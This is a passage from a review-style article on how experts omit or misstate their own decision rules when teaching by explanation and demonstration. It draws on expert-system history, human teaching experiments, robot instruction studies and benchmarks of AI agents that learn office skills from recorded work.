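Her silence lowers the probability only from 0.50 to 0.42. At the lower omission rate of 51 percent for actions, it would fall to 0.34. The surgeons' rates may be too high for office work, but the rate would have to be much lower before a learner could take silence as good evidence that nothing is missing. Listing only what the user said in a skill file amounts to assuming that the omission rate is zero.

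### Telling and showing in early expert systems

Computer scientists ran into this problem in the 1970s, when they began building expert systems, programs that give advice by applying a specialist's rules. A "knowledge engineer" would interview the specialist and write the rules into the program in the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this".

Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, recalls that building expert systems from experts' stated rules seemed promising because experts were surprisingly confident that they could state them. After nearly ten years, by his count, no more than ten systems were earning money. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, had called the transfer of knowledge from expert to machine its bottleneck. Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh tested whether this transfer gets harder as skills become more complex.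 He reports that it does, and that experts become unable to state their rules at a surprisingly low level of complexity.

Michie proposed instead that experts teach a machine the way they teach apprentices, mostly with well-chosen examples. A learning program would then work out the rules. In the best-known test of this idea, Michalski and Chilausky (1999, first published in 1980) compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases, one that a program had learned from diagnosed cases and one that came from experts.

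*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, a 1983 report by the same group (Michalski, Davis and colleagues), gives the accuracy figures. The researchers wrote the expert rules by turning plant pathologists' descriptions of how they make a diagnosis into formulas. A program derived the learned rules from a few hundred cases that pathologists had already diagnosed. The researchers then tested both sets of rules on 340 cases.

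Each rule produced a score between 0 and 1 for how well a plant matched a disease. In the expert rules, essential signs made up 80 percent of the score and confirming signs the other 20 percent. For example, the three essential signs of powdery mildew are late summer, abnormal leaves, and mildew on the upper side of the leaf. A plant with all three but only one of the two confirming signs scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The program ranks powdery mildew first but also suggests downy mildew, for which the same plant scores 0.79, because it lists every disease within 0.2 of the top score.

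| Result on 340 cases | Expert rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease somewhere among the suggestions | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of suggestions per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The learned rules put the wrong disease first, or none, in about 8 cases, and the expert rules did so in about 96. But the expert rules nearly always included the correct disease in a list of about three. The pathologists apparently knew which signs to look for but had more trouble saying how to combine them.

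Michie noticed the same thing in other experts. They could easily say which measurements were relevant to a decision, though they often included some that turned out not to matter. They were much worse at stating whole rules. Morris and colleagues similarly found that people were better at reporting how much weight they gave each attribute than how they combined the attributes. This would be a reason to trust the bookkeeper when she mentions the amount and the supplier, and to be more careful when she says "always" or "unless".

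Michie gives different soybean figures, which he credits to a 1976 paper. In his version, the learned rules were right on more than 99 percent of 376 new cases, and the rules of Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist, were right on 83 percent. Jacobsen then used the computer to improve his rules and reached 93 percent. He eventually adopted the learned rules for his own use.

Jacobsen closed more than half of the gap once he could see where his rules failed, so he could supply much of what his first attempt lacked. The figures don't show whether he did this by adding conditions he had omitted or by correcting ones he had misreported.

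### How fair the soybean contest was

The comparison was between explanation alone and explanation combined with examples, so it is less direct than the usual summary, "showing beats telling", suggests. Ben-David and Mandel (1995) point out in *Classification Accuracy* that the learning program also used knowledge that experts had supplied. Someone who knew about plants also had to choose which signs to record.

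Some of the expert rules' errors may come from how the researchers translated the pathologists' descriptions into formulas. Michalski and colleagues say that they assumed the 80/20 split between essential and confirming signs. They found the best cut-off score for each set of rules and the best method of combining conditions by experiment.

Later researchers had trouble checking the result. Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, passed on a note by Marion Edwards, who had tried and failed to reproduce some of the published figures from the public version of the data. That version differed from the original. In 144 cases, it recorded a plant's stem as both normal and fallen over, apparently because someone had reversed "yes" and "no".

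Edwards also found an expert rule that conflicted with the cases. The rule for rhizoctonia root rot required less rain than normal, but in the 17 cases Michalski sent her, only one plant had grown in dry conditions and ten had grown in unusually wet ones. Edwards replaced the condition with its opposite. Either the pathologist was wrong about the rain or somebody wrote the symbol backwards. The rule contained a false condition rather than missing a true one, so the low score of the expert rules may reflect misreports or copying errors as well as omissions.

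Ben-David and Mandel ran a cleaner test, although their participants were not experts. Business students graded about 95 imaginary lecturers on a five-point scale. Each lecturer had ratings on four qualities, such as teaching method and attitude towards students. The participants then wrote rules to reproduce their own grades, and most spent more than an hour on this. Learning programs received no prior knowledge from the participants. They trained on 70 percent of each participant's grades and predicted the rest.

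The students' own rules had an average squared error of 1.27, compared with 0.53 for simple regression and 0.32 for a neural network. Guessing the overall average grade for every lecturer would have given an error of about 0.98, so the rules were on average less accurate than that guess. For each of the 14 students, the network was more accurate than the student's own rules.

Four qualities with five possible ratings each allow 625 combinations of ratings for a lecturer, and the average student wrote about 13 rules, so gaps were almost inevitable. Ben-David and Mandel also warn that the students, though used to rating lecturers, were not experienced decision-makers and, unlike Jacobsen, never got to revise their rules. Still, of the 39 students who did the grading, these 14 were the ones who finished their rules to their own satisfaction.

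Users' explanations are still worth using despite this history. The learning programs needed dozens or hundreds of judged cases, but a user who records a task once provides very few. Today's language models can also fill many gaps from general knowledge, which the programs of 1980 could not. If the bookkeeper forgets to say that an invoice needs a date, Claude will probably check for one anyway.

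General knowledge helps less with details that vary between firms. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (Nakayama, Sota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a written policy that requires a manager's approval for expenses above 250 dollars. Staff may know whether an expense of exactly 250 dollars needs approval and where to look up the manager, but the policy doesn't specify either.

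Nakayama and colleagues had a language model write skills from such policies, kept the missing details in a separate file, and then generated the skills again. On eight workflows, the share of new skills that worked the same way as versions a developer had corrected rose from 12 to 58 percent with the extra file. Some of that rise may come from a new method of comparing skills that they introduced at the same time.

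### Why experts don't notice the gap

An expert could try to compensate by asking herself what a beginner would need to hear. Unfortunately, expertise seems to make this harder too.

Nathan and Koedinger studied the problem in mathematics teaching, where researchers call it the expert blind spot. They asked high school teachers to rank algebra problems by difficulty. The teachers generally expected students to find story problems harder than equations, but the students did worse on the equations. For someone fluent in algebra, the equation is the easy part left after reading the story. Nathan and Petrosino later found that future teachers with more advanced mathematical training were more likely to make this mistake.

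Pamela Hinds found a similar effect in 1999 when she asked people to predict how long novices would take to learn a task with a mobile phone. Experts underestimated the time more than people with moderate experience did. Techniques meant to correct this, such as asking people to recall their own early difficulties, did not help the experts much. Telling the bookkeeper to imagine she is training a new colleague may therefore help less than expected.

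In 2001, Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer compared experts' and beginners' instructions for wiring an electronic circuit. The experts' instructions were more abstract and had fewer concrete details. Novices who learned from beginners did better on that circuit, but those who learned from experts did better on a different one afterwards.

That second result partly favors expert narrators, because a skill has to work on new cases. An expert's abstract remark may generalize better than a beginner's list of clicks, and a recording already shows the clicks. But the recording doesn't show how the remark connects to the clicks, such as which features of an invoice make it "unusual".

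### Hard cases are easier to explain

The theory of automatic steps also predicts that experts will report their steps well when a case is too unusual for their practiced routine. They have to think such a case through, so the steps pass through working memory again.

Another of Beilock and Carr's golf experiments provides good evidence for this. They gave some skilled golfers a strangely shaped and weighted putter, which forced the golfers to pay attention to a movement they normally made without thinking. These golfers remembered much more about their putts than skilled golfers who used an ordinary putter.

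In the 1940s, Adriaan de Groot asked chess players, including grandmasters, to think aloud while choosing a move in a difficult position. The grandmasters could describe the moves they were considering and how the opponent might reply. They did not search much further ahead than weaker players, but the moves that first came to mind were better, and they said little about why. So even when experts think hard, they mostly report their deliberate reasoning and may leave out the recognition that started it.

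Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters make decisions, tells of a lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a burning house moments before the floor collapsed into a basement fire. The lieutenant credited extrasensory perception. When Klein's team went through the incident with him, he recalled that the room had been too hot and too quiet for the small kitchen fire he thought he was fighting.

The firefighter's first account contained both kinds of error, since he omitted the heat and the quiet and gave a false reason instead. His later account is far more useful to another firefighter, although nobody can prove that those details made him act at the time.

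Experts can also leave out unusual cases because they don't remember them. Morozova and colleagues interviewed four transplant surgeons, who sometimes struggled to recall specific examples because cases in which their skill had prevented a complication didn't register in their memory. Similarly, the bookkeeper may remember the fraudulent invoice she once paid but not the twenty she stopped.

A recording avoids this problem because she can speak while the case is in front of her. But the companies suggest recording repetitive tasks, the ones she is most likely to do automatically. If an odd invoice turns up during those ten minutes, she will say more about it than about all the others, unless she falls silent while she works it out.

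## Studies of people teaching a learner by showing and telling

The bookkeeper's omissions and misreports lead to a flawed skill only if the learner can't make up for them. A colleague sitting beside her might notice that she always glances at the account number and ask why. To find out how well learners make up for such errors and gaps, researchers have people teach something and then watch what the learner does in new cases. The learners in these studies include other people, robots, simulated agents and a language model that writes programs.

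### A game with a hidden rule

In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) paired people online for a collecting game. The learner had eight seconds per round to steer a robot around a screen, picking up colored shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. The learner could see the shapes and colors, but only the teacher could see the points. After watching the learner play, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the level as a demonstration. Each pair played ten rounds.

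Under the rule, circles earned points, squares lost points, and triangles were worth nothing. Color determined how many points a circle earned or a square lost. For half of the pairs, pink circles were the most valuable objects.

Some of the teachers could also see the learner's screen. The others saw only the points, so they knew which objects were good but not what those objects looked like to the learner. These are the average final scores of the 164 pairs:

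| Method of teaching | Teacher saw shapes and colors | Teacher saw only points |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played alone without seeing the points also averaged 59, so chat from a teacher who couldn't see the shapes didn't raise the average score. People who played alone and could see the points averaged 168, about what a learner who knew the rule perfectly would score.

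The teachers' messages explain the collapse. Teachers who shared the learner's view gave rules, such as "pink is high positive". Teachers who didn't had to talk about particular objects or places, as in "top left corner is the best", which was true of the level they had just watched but useless for the next one. The bookkeeper's "I'm leaving this one" has the same weakness unless she says what about it made her leave it.

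When teacher and learner see different things, whether demonstrations are the safer choice depends on which of them is missing information. In the game, the learner could see the shapes and colors of whatever the teacher picked up, and could work out the rule from those. With a recorded skill, the learner is usually the one missing information. The bookkeeper knows the supplier's history and Claude sees only the invoice, so her words may be its only clue to the feature her decision depends on.

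Sumers and colleagues also estimated what each learner had come to value by applying a method much like inverse reinforcement learning to the learner's choices. Demonstration was more robust, and learners who watched demonstrations were better at picking up the general rule that circles are good. Language was more precise when it worked, since only learners who received chat messages from a teacher with the same view gave enough weight to the most valuable combination of shape and color.

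But the precise teachers left things out. Many told the learner about the best circles immediately but mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless. They did this even though the rule was short, they had all of it in front of them, and they weren't experts working from habit. People apparently say what seems most useful first and may not get to the rest.

Sumers and colleagues suggest starting with demonstrations and then correcting the learner in words. Their teachers had a big advantage in making corrections because they watched the learner play after every message and could respond to its mistakes. Someone who records a skill in Claude instead sees a written draft before the agent has done anything.

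### Rules that combine several conditions

A follow-up, *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), varied how complicated the rule was. Objects now differed in color, shape and fill (solid or hollow), giving eight kinds, each worth either +1 or −1. The simplest rules depended on one feature, such as "blue is good". An intermediate rule might be "solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes are good". Under that rule, knowing only an object's color or only its fill doesn't help, because half the objects of each color and half of each fill are good. At the end, learners had to state the value of all eight kinds.

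In the 208 pairs who finished, learners taught by chat knew more than those taught by demonstration, and the gap grew as the rules became more complicated. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. The statistical evidence for this is weak (p = 0.045), and some teachers may have simplified a hard rule on purpose. But the effect is what one would expect if learners who see a teacher collect mostly triangles conclude that triangles are good.

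In a second experiment with 284 pairs, the researchers hid the features from some of the teachers. As in 2020, this made teaching by chat much less effective, while demonstrations remained about as effective.

A bookkeeper who holds invoices only when they are both large and from a new supplier is following one of the harder kinds of rule. If she only demonstrates it, the learner will probably infer just one of the two conditions. One sentence of explanation could prevent that, as long as it mentions both.

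Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, found a similar pattern with pairs of neural networks that invented their own signals. The teacher network could send either two demonstrations or a ten-symbol message. Demonstrations worked better on new rules when there were three colors and three shapes, but messages worked better when there were four or more of each. This may be partly because the number of possible situations grows much faster than the number of colors and shapes a message has to describe. Going from three of each to six raises the number of possible sets of three objects from 84 to 7,140, but the number of colors and shapes only from 6 to 12.

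How informative a demonstration is also depends on whether the person is trying to teach. *Showing versus Doing* (2026), which Mark Ho and colleagues first presented in 2016, compared people who simply moved across a grid of colored tiles with people who did it to show a learner how. The learner didn't know which colors were safe. People who were showing visited a wider variety of safe tiles. They also returned to places they had already been an average of 1.38 times per round, compared with 0.10 for people just doing the task.

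Those loops make sense as a signal ("look, this one is fine") but not as a way to cross the grid. A learner that mistakes them for part of the task will copy them. Similarly, if the bookkeeper opens an invoice twice so that Claude can see the supplier field clearly, the skill may include an instruction to open every invoice twice.

However, people don't always choose informative demonstrations. In the 2020 collecting game, a teacher's own score didn't count during demonstrations, so the teacher could have picked up a single bad object to reveal its value. Most just played for the highest score. Similarly, the bookkeeper might not think to show Claude a small invoice from a new supplier, even though it would be very informative.

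### Teaching soccer tactics by narrated demonstration

The closest of these studies to a recorded skill is *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025). In it, 20 competitive soccer players each taught one tactic to a system that turned their teaching into a program. Each player wore a mixed-reality headset on a lawn and saw virtual teammates, opponents and a goal. They acted out the tactic twice, moving around and using controllers to pass and shoot, while explaining what they were doing.

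The system recorded video, controller actions and speech. It inserted the actions into the transcript at the moments they happened, so that "move here" came with the coordinates of "here". OpenAI's 5.0-mini, a language model that can also read images, then wrote a program from the transcript and a sample of video frames. The program consisted of actions, such as moving or passing, and conditions for moving from one action to the next, such as "the player has the ball".

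To decide where to move, the program gives every spot on the field a score for each condition and combines the scores with simple arithmetic:

A and B = A × B

A or B = A + B

not A = 1 − A

It then rescales the results into probabilities and picks a spot at random according to them.

Suppose the player should draw a defender to either side of the field while staying open for a pass. One spot on the left scores 0.9 for a clear passing lane, 0.8 for being on the left and 0 for being on the right. Its combined score is 0.9 × (0.8 + 0) = 0.72.

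One player in the study taught this tactic by moving to the side while staying near the teammate with the ball. The player talked about luring the opponent to the side but never mentioned staying close to the teammate. The model wrote a program that required only a position at the side, so the virtual player could move toward the goal, far from the teammate.

Leaving out a condition has the same effect as scoring it 1 everywhere on the field. With the numbers above, a distant spot with the same lane and side scores would also get 0.72, and the program would choose it as often as the nearby one. If the program had included closeness, with a score of 0.9 for the nearby spot and 0.1 for the distant one, the totals would have been 0.65 and 0.07.

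Both demonstrations contained the missing information, since the player stayed close to the teammate. Kim and colleagues report that the model usually captured what players said but often failed to infer from the video what they intended. A newer model would probably infer more from the video, but it would still have to decide which of the many things true of both demonstrations mattered to the player. Masked IRL has the same problem when its language model marks a relevant number as irrelevant.

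### How good the first programs were

The players scored the programs in two ways. For correctness, they watched the program run three times and rated it on a list of requirements, such as passing to a teammate, with 0, 1 or 2 points for each. For completeness, they sketched the decisions they had meant to teach and compared the sketch with a diagram of the program:

completeness = elements of the player's sketch found in the program / all elements of the player's sketch

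On the first attempt, correctness averaged 70 percent and completeness 77 percent. The results varied a lot from player to player, with standard deviations of 24 and 29 points.

Completeness doesn't penalize additions. If the model adds a condition the player never intended, the program can still contain every element of the sketch and score 100 percent. Completeness is a reasonable measure of omissions but would miss many false rules.

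Kim and colleagues then looked at how the players had talked. For ten players, the program scored above 80 percent on correctness or completeness. Nine of them had stated the purpose behind their actions, for instance that a pass should go to a teammate "so that they can score". Seven had covered more than one possible outcome, such as shooting if the shot was open and passing if it wasn't.

This is some of the only direct evidence about which remarks produce good programs. It fits the idea that a learner needs goals and conditional rules, but it isn't strong. Among the other ten players, the researchers mention only three who failed to explain their purposes and four who ignored alternative outcomes. As many as seven of these weaker teachers may therefore have stated their purposes too, and a difference between nine and seven out of ten could easily be chance.

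The players had also read the list of requirements before they started, so that their teaching would cover it. Someone who says the pass is "so that they can score" may just be repeating an item on the list, and the program then gets points for that same item. A user recording office work has no such list, and might leave out a purpose that seems too obvious to mention.

The study also had no group that demonstrated in silence or explained without demonstrating. It shows that narrated demonstrations can produce decent programs after two recordings, but without those groups it can't show how much the narration contributed.

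### What corrections fixed

The players could point out problems after seeing the diagram and again after watching the program run, by speaking and marking places on the field or parts of the diagram. The model then revised the program. Because time was limited, players could have at most two rounds of feedback and revision, and 16 of the 20 had one.

One correction raised completeness by an average of 17 points among the 12 players in that analysis (p = 0.03). Correctness rose by only 7 points among 18 players, which could be chance (p = 0.10), and it varied more between players afterwards than before. Players' average rating of whether the program was good enough to teach someone else rose from 3.5 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale, which is still lukewarm.

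Seven players saw no improvement on either measure. Four of them had a program that got stuck waiting for a condition that never came true, and the screen didn't show which condition it was. Two wanted the virtual player to run in a curve, which the system couldn't represent. The equivalent for an office agent would be a rule that depends on a document it can't open.

The remaining failures came from missing context. To save time, the researchers had left the original recordings out of some revision requests. Two players assumed the system still remembered what they had taught it, and the model deleted branches they wanted. One of them ended with "Okay, we can stop here", meaning the feedback session, and the model cut the program short at that point.

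This could also happen with recorded skills. Anthropic doesn't keep the video or the audio, so when a user records the task again to fix a skill, Claude may have only the text of the old skill. If that text doesn't include the reason for a rule, Claude might remove the rule because of a casual remark in the new recording.

Most players enjoyed the process. Nineteen of the 20 said teaching was easy and 18 said correcting was easy, even though the program got almost a third of the requirements wrong on its first attempt.

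### What people expect a listener to fill in

The surgeons in the earlier studies left out steps that had become automatic. People also leave out what they trust the listener to work out. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, collected 750 instructions to see how this changes as tasks grow. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, controls a robot from camera images and written instructions.

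Fifty students watched videos of a robot doing 15 tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl or clearing up toys. They had to work out what the robot's user wanted and write how they would ask another person for the same thing. The researchers broke each task into events, each with an action, an object and a destination, and computed three figures for every instruction.

Someone who wants a banana and an apple moved might say "Put the fruit in the bowl." The task has two events and so six components. The instruction covers all six, so its coverage is 1. But "fruit" names the objects only indirectly, and the listener has to look at the table to see which objects are meant. So only four of the six components are explicit, which gives a groundedness of 0.67. The instruction also expresses two events as one, so its decomposition is 0.5.

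| Average per instruction | One event | Three or more events |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Coverage | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Groundedness | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Decomposition | 1.00 | 0.21 |

On longer tasks, then, people dropped about a quarter of the components altogether and left most of the rest for the listener to resolve.

Xu and Wu next measured how much each kind of gap hurts a robot's performance. They used a language model to write instructions with particular gaps for 120 simulated tasks and gave them to three robot-control models. The best of these, π0.5, succeeded 38 percent of the time when the instructions had no gaps. On tasks with several events, it succeeded 23.5 percent of the time.

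| Kind of instruction | Example | Success lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to things indirectly | "Put the yellow fruit in the container" | 2.8 |
| Gives the result instead of the action | "The banana should be in the bowl" | 4.5 |
| Groups several moves under one verb | "Put the mug and the bowl in the left bin" | 7.6 |
| Describes a whole set | "Put all the yellow objects in the left bin" | 10.4 |
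| Leaves out objects and destinations | "Put it away" | 11.1 |
| Gives only the purpose | "I want to clear the table" | 15.2 |

The robots performed fairly well when the missing information was visible in the scene, but much worse when it could not be found anywhere.

The last row is compatible with the soccer study, because the best teachers there stated purposes while showing the actions, whereas here the purpose replaced the action. A robot can't learn where anything goes from "I want to clear the table" alone. If a user said it over a recording of someone putting plates in the dishwasher, the robot could learn why the plates are being moved and guess what to do with a glass. This is a good argument for having users narrate a demonstration instead of just typing a goal.

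Xu and Wu treat the fully itemized command as ideal because they test each instruction on the scene it was written for. A skill has to work on new scenes. "Put all the yellow objects in the left bin" would apply to a yellow cup added later, which a list of the original objects would miss. People described whole sets most often when the task followed a simple rule, so some of what counts as compression in this study may be what a skill should contain.

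Claude is also far better at language than these robot models and would have no trouble with "all the yellow objects". The figures for what people leave out are therefore more useful here than the figures for how much those omissions hurt the models' performance. But the figures for omissions come from people guessing someone else's goal from a video. A bookkeeper explaining her own work knows more than they did, and may leave out more as a result.

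### Combining words with actions

Earlier computer systems combined speech with demonstrations. PLOW (James Allen and colleagues, 2007) learned web tasks from a single demonstration that the user explained along the way. SUGILITE (2017) learned smartphone tasks from spoken commands and demonstrations, and its successor PUMICE (2019) prompted users to explain concepts it had no definition for. PUMICE would presumably have asked the bookkeeper what "large" meant, whereas a skill writer today might fill in a number without asking.

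Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested how much combining actions and language helps a robot work out a person's goal. A simulated person takes turns with the robot to cook one of 30 recipes, and begins by stating two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast". After every action, a language model lists the dishes that would fit both the words and the actions so far. The robot then plans a few steps ahead and takes the action that would help most with the likely dishes.

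It can also ask a question when it is uncertain enough. The researchers measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all goals are equally likely. The robot asks when

−Σ p(g) log p(g) > C × log(n)

where p(g) is the probability of goal *g*, *n* is the number of plausible goals, and *C* is the cost of interrupting. The cost jumps after each question and then falls again, so the robot doesn't pester the cook.

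The table gives the results of 967 simulated runs in which the robot didn't know the list of recipes. All the rows use the same small language model.

| What the robot used | Unnecessary steps per run | Share of time its top guess was right |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences only | 13.1 | 56% |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 50% |
| Preferences and actions | 4.9 | 58% |
| Preferences, actions and questions | 4.1 | 75% |

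Combining words and actions removed more than half of the unnecessary steps. Some of that reduction probably came from planning ahead, which the preferences-only version didn't do. The combination barely improved the robot's top guess about the dish, but questions did improve it, with an average of about two per run. With three human partners, the real robot managed similar tasks but also made mistakes, such as pouring oil into a bowl for a salad when the person didn't want that step.

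Under the question rule, a learner that relies too heavily on a mistaken remark can fail to ask the question that would have revealed the mistake. Before the bookkeeper speaks, the size rule and the newness rule are equally likely, so the entropy is at its maximum and the learner asks unless *C* is 1 or more. If it then gives her remark a reliability of 0.95, the entropy falls to 29 percent of the maximum, and it asks only if *C* is below 0.29. If it gives her remark a reliability of 1, the entropy is zero and it never asks.

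Movement can also convey what words can't. *Just Like This* (El Alaoui, Bigham and Rekimoto, 2026) studied instructions like "open it like this", where the speaker's hand shows how. Twelve people had to reproduce animations in a 3D castle scene, such as a door opening in a certain way, a flock of birds or a waving flag. They saw each target as a moving ghost image with no verbal description. They used speech alone, speech with pointing, and a full version that also tracked their hand movements and the distance between their hands.

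The software fits a circle to the hand's movement to work out where the hinge is, how far the door swings and how fast. It also compares the total distance the hand traveled with where the hand ended up. A hand that sweeps 75 degrees and comes back has traveled 150 degrees but ended where it began, which suggests a door that opens and then closes.

Participants said they had finished 47 percent of the tasks with speech alone, 69 percent with pointing added and 89 percent with the full version. The difference between speech alone and the full version was statistically reliable. The gap was largest for the door task, which 3 of 12 people finished with speech alone and all 12 finished when they could also use their hands.

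The researchers also compared participants' results with the target animations they had been asked to make. The full version matched the target most often, or tied for first, on all eight yes-or-no features, such as which way the door opened. None of these differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, though a study this small could easily have missed a real gain. The study therefore showed that people were satisfied more often with the full version, without establishing that their results matched the target more closely.

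The software also instructed its language model to favor the value a user stated when their hand movement implied a different one. This is sensible when someone says "ninety degrees" and waves vaguely. But if the user misspeaks while making the right movement, the model favors the wrong value, as it would if the reliability of a stated reason were set close to 1.

### Why a misreport could pass all of these tests

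These studies provide decent evidence about omissions. People left out parts of a rule shown on the screen in front of them, and the soccer program didn't recover a condition the player had acted out twice. The evidence for stating purposes is more tentative, but it seems strongest when the purpose accompanies a demonstration.

These studies provide almost no evidence about misreports. The teachers in the collecting games could hardly be wrong about which objects were good, because the points were on their screens. The simulated cooks always stated preferences that fitted their recipe, and the people in the castle scene could replay the target whenever they liked. In each case, the researchers knew the true goal but had also given it to the speaker, so nobody had to identify it by introspection.

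The soccer players did have to explain their own tactics. But Kim and colleagues had no independent record of what determined a player's decisions, and they let the players grade their own programs. They also asked players to keep their feedback consistent with what they had first taught, even if the players thought of something better. This made the scores before and after feedback comparable, but it also discouraged players from correcting mistakes they noticed in their own explanations. The system treated every explanation as accurate.

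Suppose the bookkeeper went through the same procedure. She holds invoices from new suppliers but believes she holds large ones, and the model writes a program that holds large ones. She sees it hold an 8,000-dollar invoice from an old supplier and rates its correctness at 100 percent. Then she sketches her decisions, draws a box labeled "Is it large?" and finds the same box in the program, so completeness is also 100 percent. Neither score shows that the program follows a different rule from the one she uses in her daily work.

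To catch a teacher giving a false explanation, a researcher would have to know the rule she is following, and she couldn't simply be reading it off. The introspection experiments had such rules, but none of these teaching studies used one to test how a learner responds to a false explanation.

The new cases would also have to include some where the stated rule and the true one lead to different decisions. If size and newness lead to the same decision on 95 of 100 test invoices, an agent that has learned the wrong rule still scores 95 percent. Only the other five can show that it learned the wrong rule, and if the bookkeeper grades those herself, she will mark the agent's mistakes as correct.

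## Tests of computer agents that learn from recorded work

Researchers have recently begun to test skills that come from recordings of computer work. In most of these tests, someone does a task while software records the screen and, usually, the mouse and keyboard. A language model turns the recording into written guidance, and an agent tries the task with and without the guidance. A grader, usually a program, then checks the result, such as whether a booking has the right date. Some researchers also change the task before the agent tries it, to find out whether the guidance helps beyond the recorded case.

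### Work2Skill

*Work2Skill* (October 2026) describes the most detailed of these tests. The researchers collected one recording for each of 350 tasks. Of these, 64 come from MyPCBench, a set of personal and office chores such as booking a flight or moving a card on a planning board. The other 286 come from OSWorld-Verified, which covers desktop and web programs more generally. The recordings averaged about two minutes for the MyPCBench tasks and 80 seconds for the rest. The researchers discarded any recording in which the person left out a key operation or ended with the wrong result.

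The model that writes the skill first reads the task. It can then open the recording's action log, still images, or frames from any part of the video, and it can return to them after writing a draft. Its instructions are to keep formulas, thresholds and the order of steps, but to drop misclicks and replace the recorded case's names and dates with whatever the next task requires. If the recording leaves something unclear, the model has to write a check that the agent can make on the screen, or state the limitation. A model that followed these instructions shouldn't give the bookkeeper's skill a 5,000-dollar cut-off that nobody stated.

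The agent later receives the task and the skill's text, but not the recording. The benchmark's grader marks each task from 0 to 1 by the share of requirements met, and the score is the average mark times 100. To test the skills on new cases, the researchers also wrote a version of each of the 64 chores with different names, numbers or constraints, and reused the original skills.

| Model | Demonstrated chores, no skill | With skill | Gain | Changed chores, no skill | With skill | Gain |
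|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.73 | 85.27 | 10.54 | 73.45 | 81.75 | 8.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.53 | 86.20 | 4.67 | 83.30 | 87.23 | 3.93 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.38 | 44.56 | 6.18 | 42.94 | 51.58 | 8.64 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.27 | 34.11 | 9.84 | 27.80 | 36.25 | 8.45 |

On the OSWorld tasks, the gains ranged from 3.11 to 7.50 points. So silent recordings helped all four models, and most of the benefit carried over to the changed chores. Less of it carried over if we count only perfect results. With skills, GPT-5.5 got full marks on 31 of the 64 demonstrated chores, compared with 15 without them, and on 30 of the changed ones, compared with 24.

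Opus 4.8, the strongest of the four, gained the least on all three sets of tasks. If that pattern holds for newer models, recordings will become less useful for teaching an agent how to operate software, because it will be able to work that out alone. The agent would still need some way to learn the user's preferences.

How much a skill helps also depends on how capable its author is. When Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, wrote the skills and GPT-5.5 followed them, GPT-5.5 scored only 1.08 points more than with no skill.

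### When guidance makes an agent worse

The researchers gave the same recordings to two earlier methods, ShowUI-Aloha and Demo2Tutorial, and supplied the methods' output to the agents in the same way. Testing two methods with four models on three sets of tasks gave 24 comparisons with the unaided agent. In 12 of them, the agent scored lower with the guidance.

ShowUI-Aloha's guidance lowered every model's score on the OSWorld tasks, and Demo2Tutorial's lowered the scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on the changed chores. The largest drop was 2.67 points, so some of the drops may be noise, but a user can't assume that a poor skill is harmless.

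The comparison put ShowUI-Aloha at a disadvantage. According to *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026), its traces retain intent, so an agent can understand both what someone did and why. The *Work2Skill* researchers wanted every method to deliver plain text in a common format, so they kept only the description of each action. They left out the observations, reasoning and expected results, which removed most of the "why". The low scores are therefore better evidence against bare lists of actions than against ShowUI-Aloha as designed.

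In tests with GPT-5.5 on the 64 original chores, the researchers also withheld parts of the recording from the model writing the skills. Without the still images that the recorder had matched to each action, the score fell by 10.63 points to 74.64, about the same as with no skill. The model could still take frames from the video, but it had to find the right moments itself.

Removing the log of keystrokes and clicks reduced perfect results the most, from 31 chores to 17. That test also removed the labels the recorder had drawn on the images, so it doesn't show which of the two mattered. Skills written from the video alone were worse than those written from a plain text list of actions, such as "click the Search button". Small differences in how researchers prepare a recording can evidently change the result as much as the choice of method, so a fair test of narration would have to keep them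 all the same.

### The restaurant booking

One chore shows what a silent recording can contribute. The user wants a table for ten at a restaurant called Cotogna next Friday. Before confirming the booking, the agent has to look up three other restaurants near Scranton as fallbacks and mark the top two as favorites. The booking also needs a note saying it is for an after-party.

With guidance from either earlier method, GPT-5.5 booked the table but didn't finish handling the fallbacks or check that everything was still there after refreshing the page, scoring 55 out of 100 each time. With the new method's skill, it met all eight requirements. The skill includes instructions to exclude Cotogna from the fallbacks, deal with the fallbacks before the final confirmation, and check that the date and party size haven't reset to their defaults.

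Most of this was already in the user's request, and the recording mainly helped the agent carry it out on that website. But the request doesn't define "top two". Following the skill, the agent sorts by rating and takes the first two restaurants that qualify. That is a sensible guess, but the user might have wanted the two closest to Cotogna, or the two that could best handle a rowdy party. A short remark from the user could have settled this, since two recorded clicks on heart icons don't reveal why the user chose those restaurants.

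### Tests that supply the goal

*Work2Skill*'s recordings contain no speech. The appendix lists the files available to the model: the task, an index, a log of actions, a log of keys and clicks, the video, a text summary and the still images. The video inspection tools return only frames, so the model could not have heard a soundtrack even if there had been one.

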